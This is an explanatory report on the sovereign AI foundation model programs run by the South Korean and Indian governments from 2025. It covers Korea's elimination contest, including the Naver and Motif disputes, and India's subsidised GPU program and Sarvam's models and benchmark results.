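# Government-Backed AI Foundation Models in South Korea and India: The Programs Begun in 2025

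## What did the two governments set out to build, and what did they give the teams?

In 2025 the governments of South Korea and India each began funding domestic organisations to build foundation models, the large AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. South Korea's science ministry set up the Independent AI Foundation Model Project, a knockout contest among company-led teams. India's electronics and IT ministry (MeitY) gave subsidised computing to a growing list of startups and academic groups through its AI program, the IndiaAI Mission. Both governments wanted a sovereign model, one that domestic organisations can train, modify and run without depending on a foreign developer. People disagree about how much of such a model may come from abroad, and a team later lost its place in the South Korean contest over this question.

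### The basic terms

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, from translation to writing software. It stores what it learns in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training data well. These numbers are also called parameters, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Everyone else has to send requests to the company that holds the weights, which sets the prices and can end access.

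Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, although the licence may limit what they do with it, and the training data and code may stay private. A government can therefore get a model it controls cheaply by taking a good American or Chinese open-weight model and training it further on local text. Training from scratch costs more because the developer starts from freshly initialised weights, which hold no knowledge, and has to supply all the data and computing that turn them into a working model.

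### Why a state might pay for its own model

The immediate prompt in both countries was the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025. India's MeitY called for proposals ten days later, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*. In February, South Korean officials drew up a plan, *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), that treated the release as an opportunity for latecomers. They estimated that Korean models were more than a year behind American ones and also behind European ones.

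India's government justifies its program largely by language. Models for public services must learn from Indian languages and local data, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026). South Korea's ministry made a related complaint, quoted in ACerS Bulletin's *AI with national nuances*, that most benchmarks rely on English-language measures. The ministry committed 2.4 billion won to Korean test sets. Seoul also wanted to protect national security and tighten control of data, according to BusinessGhana's *How South Korea plans to best OpenAI Google others with homegrown AI*. The government also expects domestic models to spread AI through Korean industry, as Choi (2025) reports in *Korea picks 5 top teams to lead national AI development*.

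None of these reasons alone requires a country to train a model from scratch. A foreign open-weight model, trained further on Tamil or Korean text and run on a server in Chennai or Seoul, could meet much of the language need and would keep the data in the country. The case for training from scratch rests mostly on access.

That worry became concrete in June 2026, when the US government restricted exports of a new model from the American company Anthropic and use outside the United States stopped. A South Korean ministry official quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls* recalled that some people had doubted the project at first because strong foreign models already existed, and said the controls had changed the mood. Lee Jinwon, chief technology officer of the Korean company HyperAccel, expected service to return soon but thought Washington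 could reimpose controls at any time. The newspaper calls the model Mythos, while *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes a temporary ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 and similar delays to GPT 5.6 and Astra. Both national programs were about a year old by then, so the episode helps explain their later support but not why they began.

Kan and colleagues also doubt that foreign open-weight models are a safe fallback. Licences are tightening. A business that sells access to models and makes more than $20 million a year must negotiate a separate agreement with the Chinese company Moonshot before it can offer Moonshot's Kimi K3. Labs that publish weights today may also stop. A country would keep the models it had already downloaded, but they would gradually become outdated, and it might still be running a 2027 model in 2028. How much that matters depends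 on how far a domestic model would lag anyway, which Korean officials estimated in early 2025 at more than a year.

Both programs still depend on foreign-designed graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. South Korea gave its teams Nvidia GPUs, and every chip on India's official price list comes from an American company. Korean chipmakers such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI are making some progress, but Kan and colleagues judge them well behind Nvidia and AMD.

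### The Korean contest

The Korean project began as the "World Best Large Language Model" project, which officials presented in February 2025. The South Korean government's *‘국가 AI역량 강화방안’ 후속조치* (2025), a follow-up paper from April, set aside 157.6 billion won to rent 2,000 GPUs for the project.

The science ministry opened applications on 20 June. It would take up to five teams, built around Korean companies and institutions, and every team had to include university students. Teams could choose their own methods, but the ministry set the goal. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works*, a model had to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of global models released within the past six months. In its English release of 27 June, quoted in ACerS Bulletin, the ministry worded the goal more loosely as "≥95% performance against leading global models". Digital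 Today reported that the ministry used the 95 percent figure again in January 2026, when it sought an extra team.

The six-month condition means the target changes as new models are released. A team that took until summer 2026 to match the best model of summer 2025 would miss it, probably by a wide margin. Neither wording specifies which tests count. A model that scores 95 percent as high as another on a benchmark is also not necessarily 95 percent as capable, since the last few points on a test are often the hardest to gain.

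Fifteen consortia applied by the 21 July deadline. A document review cut them to ten, and after presentations the ministry announced five on 4 August: Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. Kakao and KT, two of the country's best-known technology companies, were not selected, nor were Konan Technology, the university KAIST, and Motif Technologies, a startup that later got a second chance. Reviewers assessed technical ability and experience, the quality of the goals and strategy, and the expected contribution to the country. The ministry kept the reviewers' names confidential because of worries about lobbying, according to Daum News' *S. Korea kicks off national AI team competition for sovereign LLM*. It praised the five for building from scratch and for letting other companies use their models commercially, as The Korea Times reported in *5 consortia selected to carry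 out Korea's national AI foundation model project*.

The winners had rather different plans:

- Naver Cloud, whose partners included the American startup Twelve Labs, proposed an "omni" model that takes in and produces text, images, audio and video.
- Upstage, the only team centred on startups, planned models of 100 billion to 300 billion parameters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected*, and wanted more than ten million users within three years.
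- SK Telecom aimed at AI agents for the public and for sectors such as manufacturing, cars and games.
- NC AI, which had spun off from a game company, planned a 200-billion-parameter model and versions for particular industries.
- LG AI Research wanted a general model with expert-level knowledge, for use across industry.

The ministry planned to evaluate the teams about every six months from December 2025, dropping one each time until two remained. The June call described evaluations that combined contests before the public and experts, benchmark tests, Korean-language and safety checks, and a count of derivative models built by other developers. Going from five teams to two would take three rounds, so the final choice was due at the end of 2026. A vice minister told Money Today (2026) that under the original plan the two finalists would then spend 2027 bringing their models up to world standard,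 but the timetable has since slipped.

### What the Korean teams received

Most of the support came in kind. The call promised each team 500 GPUs at first and more than 1,000 if it stayed in the competition. In August the ministry settled on either 512 Nvidia B200s or 1,024 of the older H100s for each of three teams, Upstage, NC AI and LG AI Research. The other two, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, got none for the first year because they had won the contract to rent GPUs to the government, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver, SKT, LG, NC, Upstage Selected as "National AI" Teams*. They were therefore supplying the GPUs on which the other three teams trained. Kan and colleagues put the rented pool at about 3,000 H100 equivalents, which is consistent with 1,024 for each of the three teams.

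The ministry planned to replace the rented chips in the second half of 2026 with some of the 10,000 GPUs the government was buying under a separate 1.46 trillion won budget. Allotments grew by the second round, when Motif Technologies joined and the ministry promised it 768 B200s, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call*.

All five teams asked for data. The Ministry of Science and ICT set aside 10 billion won for a joint purchase that included material from the National Archives, Statistics Korea and the Korean Intellectual Property Office. It added broadcast video worth 20 billion won, and 2.8 billion won per team for datasets of the team's own design. Its later call for joint-purchase suppliers, *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 프로젝트」 공동활용 데이터 지원사업(1차) 재공고* (2026), offered 1.35 billion won for at least 135,000 questions from professional licensing exams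 and 1 billion won for at least 20,000 harder ones from sources such as olympiads. Each question needs a step-by-step solution that also explains why the wrong answers are wrong. Suppliers may not offer data that they produced with ChatGPT or similar models, and they must let the teams make commercial use of models trained on the data.

The ministry offered to match up to 2 billion won a year of the cost of recruiting researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted the offer. Companies also had to contribute their own money, and the government's share depended on a company's size and how openly it would release its model.

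Reported totals for this support range from 200 billion to 530 billion won, mainly because they cover different periods. *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development*, in The Asia Business Daily, gives 200 billion won as the budget for 2025 alone. Daum News gives about 240 billion won, made up of 150 billion for GPUs, 62.8 billion for data and 25 billion for hiring. The 530 billion won, or about $390 million, runs through 2027. Citing Korean press reports, 黎, in *韩媒:韩国扶持五大联合体开发“主权AI”*, breaks it down into 450 billion for GPUs, the same 62.8 billion for data and up to 25 billion for hiring. The two larger totals therefore differ by 300 billion won of extra computing, presumably for the later rounds. Kan and colleagues, who call the sum a rounding error next to what American labs spend, put it at roughly $350 million without a breakdown. Their figure is closest to the 530 billion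 won, and rounding or a different exchange rate could explain the gap.

### India's growing list

India's program had no fixed number of places. The IndiaAI Mission, which funds foundation models among other things, has a budget of ₹10,370 crore (a crore is ten million), or about $1.2 billion. The call for proposals drew 67 at first and 506 by 30 April 2025. Only 43 of the 506 were for large language models, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs*.

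On 26 April the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, named Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru, as the first choice, according to Lokmat Times' *Sarvam AI selected to build India's 1st artificial intelligence foundational model* (2025). Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam AI to Build India's First Homegrown GenAI Platform in Six Months* (2025) reported that Sarvam promised to deliver in six months. It would have 4,096 H100s for that period, a number also given in IndianStartupNews' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. That is four times what any Korean team got in the first round. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) describes the planned model as an open-source model of 120 billion parameters for governance and public services, but *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* gives its size as 70 billion.

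The Indian government's mission subsidises the rent on GPUs from private cloud companies instead of supplying chips of its own. The companies bid to offer the GPUs at an hourly price. By 30 May 2025 they had offered 34,333 GPUs, and the lowest bids for an H100 of the common SXM type were ₹153 an hour on demand and ₹134 an hour when rented for a month. A headline from Digital India's *India Accelerates AI Self-Reliance* later gave 38,000 GPUs at ₹65 an hour.

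Two published figures for Sarvam's support look inconsistent. Outlook Business reports a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore (about $11 million), the largest the mission had given. The Press Information Bureau puts "financial and compute support" at ₹246.72 crore (about $29 million). Running 4,096 GPUs around the clock for six months takes about 18 million GPU-hours. At that usage, the larger sum is about ₹138 per GPU-hour, close to the market bids, and the smaller sum is 40 percent of the larger. Most likely, ₹246.72 crore is the full price of the computing and ₹98.68 crore is the part the subsidy covers, though this is not explicit in either source.

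MeitY added three more startups on 30 May. Soket AI was to build another open-source model of 120 billion parameters, for defence, healthcare and education among other uses. Gnani AI was to build a 14-billion-parameter voice model for real-time speech in several languages, and Gan AI a 70-billion-parameter text-to-speech model. Eight more organisations, including the IT company Tech Mahindra and BharatGen, a consortium centred on the engineering institute IIT Bombay, brought the total to 12 by February 2026, while IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* refers to 20 approved proposals.

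Unlike South Korea, MeitY did not set a common performance target, which would make little sense for teams building such different things. Vaishnaw urged the new teams to aim for the global top five in their own fields. The ministry also did not announce any rounds in which a team could lose its support.

| | South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | One call; 15 consortia cut to ten, then five on 4 August 2025 | Open-ended; one team in April 2025, three in May, 12 in all by February 2026 |
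| Goal | At least 95% of the performance of recent leading global models | No common figure; each team has its own type of model |
| Computing | 512 B200s or 1,024 H100s each for three teams in 2025; the other two supplied the GPUs | Subsidised rental from private clouds; 4,096 H100s for six months for Sarvam |
| Other support | Shared data, 2.8 billion won per team for its own datasets, matching funds for hiring abroad | Mainly computing |
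| Dropping teams | One about every six months until two remain (original plan) | No elimination rounds announced |

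## How has South Korea's contest gone?

The contest has had two evaluations, and both ended in a dispute. In January 2026 the science ministry disqualified Naver Cloud, an early favourite, for using parts of a Chinese model. In August it eliminated Motif Technologies, whose model scored highest among the four entrants on a respected international index. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain, and the ministry expects to choose two of them in February 2027.

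### Round one and the borrowed encoders

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January. It gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for an expert review and 25 for user tests. Of the benchmark points, 20 came from 13 widely used international tests, 10 from tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body, and 10 from tests specific to each team's target. Ten outside specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs, and 49 experienced AI users, including startup founders, tried websites built on the models.

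LG AI Research scored highest, with 90.2 points against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. LG led all three parts of the evaluation and got full marks from users. NC AI finished last and was eliminated. Under the original plan, the other four teams would have continued, but the ministry also removed Naver Cloud because its model failed the originality requirement.

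Naver's "omni" model, which had to handle images and sound, used vision and audio encoders from Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A language model needs encoders, which are separate neural networks, to turn images and sound into lists of numbers it can process alongside words. Jie reports in The Investor that the vision encoder used trained weights from Qwen 2.5-VL 32B, in a form that did not allow Naver to update them.

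The teams knew that the ministry wanted models trained from scratch, but Kan and colleagues report that it did not make clear which open-source parts were acceptable until after the teams had submitted. It then decided that a team could borrow a foreign architecture (the design of a network) but had to train even the auxiliary components from freshly initialised weights. The wording of the ministry's public explanation was stricter, since it also asked for self-developed architectures. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung's comments were closer to the looser rule. He said a team could start from an existing open model if it completely reset the weights and rebuilt them with its own data.

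Naver argued that the encoders were separate networks that only fed the main model, and that it had already developed its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. The ministry did not change its mind. Naver accepted the decision and declined to re-enter the contest.

The Qwen encoders came without licence restrictions, and nobody could have taken Naver's copy away. If the purpose of a sovereign model is secure access, using them did little harm. The disqualification makes more sense if the contest was testing whether a team can build every part of a model itself, since Naver had not submitted its own encoders, which might have proved it could. If Naver really had such encoders, a clear rule before the deadline would probably have kept it in the contest.

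Some other teams faced plagiarism accusations over open-source code and encoders after they showed their models in December 2025. The ministry disqualified only Naver on these grounds.

### A fourth team joins

The ministry had planned for four teams in the second round but now had three. It opened the empty place to everyone who had applied in 2025, including the two teams it had just removed, and to other qualified companies. Ryu promised that a late entrant would get as much time as the others, even if the next evaluation slipped past June.

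A company that had lost in 2025 could now join halfway through. Critics objected that the government was changing its original rules (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

The place went to Motif Technologies, a company of fewer than 30 people that had raised about $17 million. Its first model, released in June 2025, had only 2.6 billion parameters. The columnist 안 (2026) writes in *독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것* that Motif was less of a newcomer than this suggests. It had spun out of Moreh, a company that writes software for running AI on GPUs and had published a Korean model of 102 billion parameters in late 2024. Motif built the 314-billion-parameter Motif 3 in five months with about 700 GPUs.

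### Four models in round two

All four teams published the weights of their new models in July 2026. The South Korean government had asked the testing firm Artificial Analysis to measure the models on version 4.1.1 of its Intelligence Index (AA Index), which combines nine tests into a score out of 100. The areas tested include office tasks, banking tools, coding, science, long documents and the tendency to invent facts.

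| Team | Model | AA Index | Ministry's total, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 37 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | 65.8 |

The two startups had the best index scores and the smallest models. Kan and colleagues put both models at less than half the size of those from LG and SK Telecom, which implies more than 600 billion parameters for each of the larger two. LG, which had led the benchmarks in round one, now came last on the index. It had enlarged its earlier model instead of training a new one from scratch, according to *'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'…모델별 전략 뜯어보니* (정, 2026). This presumably complied with the rule that Naver was found to have broken, because LG was reusing its own weights.

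According to the ministry, Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world on the index and first among models from outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Kan and colleagues call Motif 3 the best open model from outside China, ahead of Nemotron 3 Ultra from Nvidia and Inkling from the American startup Thinking Machines.

One estimate is that the computing behind Motif 3, including experiments, would cost about $15 million at current prices. This seems plausible, since the 768 GPUs that the ministry promised Motif would supply about 2.8 million GPU-hours in five months, which works out at a little over $5 an hour. The estimate excludes salaries, data and whatever Motif inherited from Moreh, so another country would probably have to spend more to reproduce the model. Even at several times that price, many governments could afford a model of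 this quality.

### How the benchmark leader finished last

On 18 August the ministry announced that Motif had been eliminated. The three parts of the evaluation had the same weights as in January, but their contents had changed. The AA Index now supplied 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and the NIA's tests, which cover Korean, safety, maths and knowledge, supplied 15. The ministry also invited 200 members of the public to join the user tests, chosen at random within quotas for age and sex, and 185 took part.

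The ministry first published only averages and gaps. Two days later it added the top score in each part. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) lists these scores. The ministry released the teams' full results on 27 August, after Motif had objected, according to *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"* (장, 김 and 이, 2026).

| Part | Points available | Highest score | Average | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
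| AA Index | 25 | 11.9 (Motif) | 9.48 | 11.9 |
| NIA benchmarks | 15 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) | 13.05 | 12.7 |
| Expert review | 35 | 29.5 (LG) | 28.75 | 27.1 |
| Users: 49 startup heads | 15 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) | 10.53 | 14.1 for both user groups |
| Users: 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.6 (LG) | 7.03 | |

Motif ranked first of the four teams on the index but last on the other three measures. Its index score was 3.2 points above the average of its three rivals, but it was 0.5 points below their average on the NIA tests, 2.2 below with the experts and 4.6 below with the users. Overall, it finished 4 points below their average.

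Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about 4 points in the evaluation. The ministry seems to have divided every index score by four to convert it from a 100-point scale to a 25-point one. Motif 3's exact index score was 47.4, according to 유 (2026), in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*, and a quarter of that is 11.85. No model scores close to 100 on this index, so the method leaves much of the 25-point range unused. The users' scores were also out of 25 but had a wider spread, with a gap of 5.0 points between first and last. The experts' part was worth the most, but the gap there was only 2.4 points.

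This choice of scale determined which team was eliminated. If the ministry had given the best of the four models the full 25 points and scaled the others against it, Motif would have finished with about 78.9 points and LG with about 77.6, so LG would have been eliminated instead. Neither method is clearly right, and the ministry chose its method before it knew the scores. But because the result depended on the scaling, it is weak evidence that Motif was the worst of the four teams.

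### Motif's objection

Motif at first accepted the result, but on 25 August it filed an objection, which it made public two days later. It asked for the detailed scores, the reasoning behind the conversion formula, and the experts' criteria. It also asked whether the users had known which company's model they were testing. It did not ask for its place back and said it would stay out of round three whatever happened.

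Some teams had asked for blind user tests because a famous name might sway the users. The ministry thought blinding would achieve little, since a user can identify a model with a well-chosen prompt, according to 이 (2026), in *모티프 이의신청 결과 통보 임박, 독파모 최종전 영향 줄까*. That worry is reasonable for a determined tester but less convincing for 185 ordinary people, most of whom would probably not try.

Kim Kyung-man, the ministry official in charge of AI policy, defended the scoring (남, 2026, *과기정통부, 독파모 평가 '공정성·기업 보호' 최우선…"투명한 절차로 이의신청 심의*). He accepted that Motif's index score was excellent but said that making a good model and putting it to use are different abilities, and the project aims at both. After round one, critics had told the ministry to give more weight to use, so it raised the experts' points for this from 10 to 15. The teams had agreed to the criteria, and the ministry had published them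 on 17 June. Kim said the ministry had also asked evaluators to judge the models and prototypes and ignore polished interfaces.

A separate committee reviewed the objection. According to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*, Motif had little chance because the committee was to look mainly for procedural faults, while Motif's complaint was mostly about the test's design. On 10 September the agency that runs the contest told Motif that the committee had dismissed the objection. 김 (2026), in *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*, reported that the notice reportedly contained no reasons and that the ministry promised to explain them to Motif separately.

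### Was it the wrong decision?

Kan and colleagues think so. In their experience, a gap of ten or more points on the index has almost always meant a large difference in capability. They could accept that a model tuned to the benchmarks did not deserve first place, but they call last place "baffling". They also object that outsiders don't know what tasks the users tried or what the experts meant by headings such as "ecosystem impact", which seem to favour large companies. They heard that some experts feared foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad. That would be an odd reason to mark Motif down, since the contest requires every team to publish its models.

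Motif's rivals accused it of that kind of tuning. AfterQuery, an American company that finds a model's weak areas and supplies data to fix them, had announced on LinkedIn that it was Motif 3's only data partner. An employee of one rival told 장 and colleagues that Motif should publish its scores from before and after the collaboration. Motif replied that it had wanted to improve the model's performance as an agent, not only its benchmark scores.

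The published results do not settle this. Motif 3 came last on the NIA tests, as one might expect of a model tuned to a different benchmark, but all four teams' scores were so close that the ranking means little. 안 argues that the high index score deserves more weight because Artificial Analysis had recently rebuilt the index around agent tasks, on which most models still do poorly. Running all four models on a new set of tests would be the straightforward check.

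안 narrowly sides with the ministry on the elimination, treating the contest as procurement. The government is also building services to bring AI to the public, and it needs suppliers that will still be running models in several years. SK Telecom has phone subscribers, LG has its sister companies and devices, and Upstage has a web portal, while Motif had a capable model but no product yet. This is probably the best defence of the result, although it fits badly with the project's stated goal of a model close to the world's best.

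The scoring could also encourage companies to buy outlets for their own models. Upstage agreed in May to buy the operator of the Daum portal, where it plans to offer its model, and the experts counted this plan in its favour. An outside company's decision to use Solar Open 2 would be much stronger evidence that the model is useful, but 안 notes that the scoring may not distinguish between the two.

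Usefulness is also hard to measure. The National Assembly's research service has recommended judging the project by actual use and market share, but little reliable data exists on who uses Korean models. Several academics interviewed for *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) asked for a wider range of benchmarks and a clearer definition of usability in round three. One of them, Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University, suggested measuring response times, running costs and results from industry trials. These measures would address much of Motif's complaint while keeping the ministry's aim.

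### How far the models are from the target

On the AA Index, the three remaining teams were far from the ministry's 95 percent target in August. They would have missed it even if measured against Motif 3, since Upstage reached 78 percent of that model's score, SK Telecom 74 percent and LG 65 percent. Nine models ranked above Motif 3, so the teams were even further behind the leader. Motif 3 would have met the target only if the best score in the world had been below 50.

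The teams have until early 2027, but the government no longer seems to take the figure very seriously. Ryu called it a vague standard in October (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*). At a parliamentary hearing that month, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, described a more modest aim for round three, a model close to the open models in use around the world. He was answering an opposition member who said the project had little to show for its publicity (서 and 안, 2026, *'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다"*). A week earlier, Bae had written in a post that many Korean workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models.

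### The Frontier AI project

The South Korean government began to rethink the contest in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Over the next two months, companies and experts told the ministry that the contest was too small to keep up. Many also thought it was spreading resources too thinly, Ryu said in an interview with 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. The ministry planned to give each team about 1,000 GPUs in the second half of 2026, which would not produce a frontier model.

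The ministry therefore plans a separate Frontier AI project. The state would invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), and private investors would match it. The state's share is about nine times the largest published total for the contest. The state would spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won on training data, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*.

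Ryu thinks aiming for parity with the richest American companies is unrealistic, even with this money, and hopes for models comparable to the best Chinese open ones. The South Korean government has also stated a more ambitious aim, to overtake the open models of Moonshot and Alibaba. The ministry is still working on a precise target.

The contest's two finalists may get some preference, but they will not join the project automatically. The ministry also wants to admit companies from outside the contest, including startups, so Motif could in principle apply. The ministry has not decided whether to set up a special company for the project or whether to allow foreign investment.

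Ryu's briefing on 2 October left reporters unsure whether the contest would continue, and the ministry issued a clarification that night. Round three began in September and will run until the end of January 2027. The ministry will pick the final two teams in mid-February and support them through 2027 as planned. This time it intends to have the companies confirm in writing that they understand the criteria.

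On 2 November, President Lee Jae-myung asked parliament to approve a 2027 budget with 21.3 trillion won for AI, semiconductors and related projects, nearly twice the 2026 amount (AsiaOne, *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment in record budget*, 2026). The 4.7 trillion won for a domestic model comes on top of that (Stan, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*, 2026). The ministry wants to invite applications as soon as parliament approves the money in December and to choose the recipients as early as February. Companies would have to apply before they know who has won the contest. An industry expert who had served on the contest's review panel told 이 that this was bound to confuse them.

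## What has India's program produced?

India's results have come as separate launches because it ran no contest. In February 2026, Sarvam AI, the first team the government chose, unveiled two models trained from scratch, almost four months later than it had promised. In independent tests, they rank behind foreign models of similar size, and most of the evidence that they lead in Indian languages comes from Sarvam itself. At least three other teams have launched models, including several speech systems. In November, Sarvam began selling access to Chinese models, which started an argument about what the public support was for.

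### Sarvam-M

On 23 May 2025, four weeks after the government selected it, Sarvam released Sarvam-M, a model with 24 billion parameters. This was the company's first release after its selection, but it was not the model Sarvam had promised. Sarvam made it by further training Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Base-2503, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, according to NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m* (2025). Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* explains that the M stands for Mistral.

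Sarvam also used other foreign models to answer prompts. It collected 11.5 million prompts from public datasets, cut them to 3.7 million, and decided to have about a third answered in ten Indian languages. Of the three models it compared for this work, DeepSeek's R1 wrote the best answers in formal Indian languages. Some of the generated answers had a political slant. One reply to a question about American elections stated that China never interferes in other countries' affairs. Sarvam flagged about 0.5 percent of the answers for bias and regenerated them.

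In the company's own tests, the extra training raised scores on Indian-language benchmarks by an average of 20 percent. The score on school maths problems in Indian languages typed in Latin letters rose from 44 to 82 percent, while the score on English general knowledge fell by about a point. The gains are plausible because Mistral's model was weak to begin with and handled whole numbers in Hindi poorly. They also suggest that a country can make substantial progress on language ability by adapting a foreign model.

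The release drew ridicule from Deedy Das, an investor at the American firm Menlo Ventures. He pointed out that Sarvam-M had only 23 downloads in two days, while a model by two Korean students had about 200,000 in a month. Outlook Business' *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu Weighs In on Sarvam-M* reports that he called this "embarrassing". He also argued that nobody was asking for a slightly better Indian-language model of this size, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam's Indic AI model*.

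The early download count was a poor measure, since downloads had reached 269,186 by 4 June, according to the blog post *Trying the Sarvam-M 24B Indic LLM* (2025). In February 2026 Das said "I was wrong" (Gupta, 2026, *Silicon Valley critic takes U-turn on Indian startup Sarvam AI*), but he was praising Sarvam's speech and document-reading models, so the complaint about Sarvam-M largely stands. Sarvam has since withdrawn Sarvam-M from its paid service and directs users to the model's successor, according to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M (Deprecated)*.

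### The models of February 2026

Sarvam launched that successor, Sarvam 105B, and the smaller Sarvam 30B on 18 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It published the weights in March. Six months from Sarvam's selection was late October 2025, so the launch was almost four months late, or less if the six months began when the GPUs arrived. The larger model has 105 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the 120 billion the ministry had described.

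Both models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token (a short piece of text) passes through only a small part of the network. Sarvam 105B uses about 10 billion of its parameters at a time and Sarvam 30B about 2.4 billion, which reduces the computing power needed to run them. Sarvam trained the larger model on 12 trillion tokens and the smaller one on 16 trillion, according to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. The data included code, web pages, maths and specialist material, with a substantial share in the ten most-spoken Indian languages. Sarvam also invested heavily in synthetic data (text written by models).

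Both models count as trained from scratch, and Sarvam ran every stage of the training in India. Chief executive Pratyush Kumar's claim at the launch that there was "no data dependency", reported in Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026), seems too strong. Sarvam took some of its later training prompts from open datasets, and NVIDIA's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* lists Nvidia's Nemotron datasets among the tools Sarvam used. The larger model also uses an attention design that DeepSeek introduced, which South Korea's rules would have allowed.

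Computing time alone probably does not explain the delay. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token, or roughly 10²⁴ calculations for the two models together. At a third of their top speed, H100s would need about 800,000 GPU-hours for that, less than 5 percent of the 18 million that Sarvam's allotment could supply in six months. The estimate leaves out experiments, synthetic data and later training stages, which can easily take more computing time than the main run. Nvidia also says that Sarvam's early clusters were unreliable during month-long runs.

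### How good are they?

Sarvam compared the 105B model with three open-weight models of roughly similar size. The model beat GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 13 of 14 tests. But GLM-4.5-Air scored higher on Artificial Analysis' AA Index, according to that company's *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026).

| Test | Run by | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
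| General knowledge (MMLU Pro) | Sarvam | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Sarvam | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 |
| Customer-service tasks with tools (Tau2) | Sarvam | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | Sarvam | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 |
| AA Index, April 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 18 | 23 | 33 |

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. In Sarvam's comparison, GLM-4.5-Air won only the test of fixing software, and Artificial Analysis found the same weakness in Sarvam's model. On a hard test of command-line work, Sarvam 105B completed 1.5 percent of the tasks and GLM-4.5-Air completed 20.5 percent. Artificial Analysis also rated Sarvam's model slightly higher than GLM-4.5-Air on agent tasks overall, which is consistent with Sarvam's Tau2 result. Much of Sarvam's table consists of exam-style questions on which all the models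 score similarly.

Sarvam 30B scored 12 on the index, against 22 for a Qwen model of similar size and 30 for Z.ai's GLM-4.7-Flash. Both Sarvam models improve on Sarvam-M, which scored 8. They use fewer parameters at a time than these rivals, which makes them cheaper to run but may explain part of the gap. These scores are not directly comparable with the South Korean results from August, because Artificial Analysis had recently rebuilt its index by then.

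More worrying for public services, the Sarvam models usually give a wrong answer instead of declining when they cannot answer correctly. On Artificial Analysis's factual test, which penalises wrong answers but not refusals, Sarvam 105B scored −60 and Sarvam 30B scored −72.

Sarvam ought to do best in Indian languages, and it reports that its 105B model won 90 percent of head-to-head comparisons in them. The company wrote the test itself, translating 110 English prompts into 22 Indian languages, each in both the native script and Latin letters. It used Google's Gemini 3 to pick the better of two answers, and supplied English reference answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to help Gemini assess whether each reply was correct and complete.

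This is a reasonable way to test many languages cheaply, but translated prompts can miss what Indians ask about, and Gemini may be a poor judge of fluency in languages with little online text, such as Santali. Artificial Analysis published no Indian-language scores with its results, so they can't be used to check the company's figure. Sarvam has released the prompts, so a panel of native speakers could repeat the comparison. A lead in Indian languages is likely, but its size will remain uncertain until someone does.

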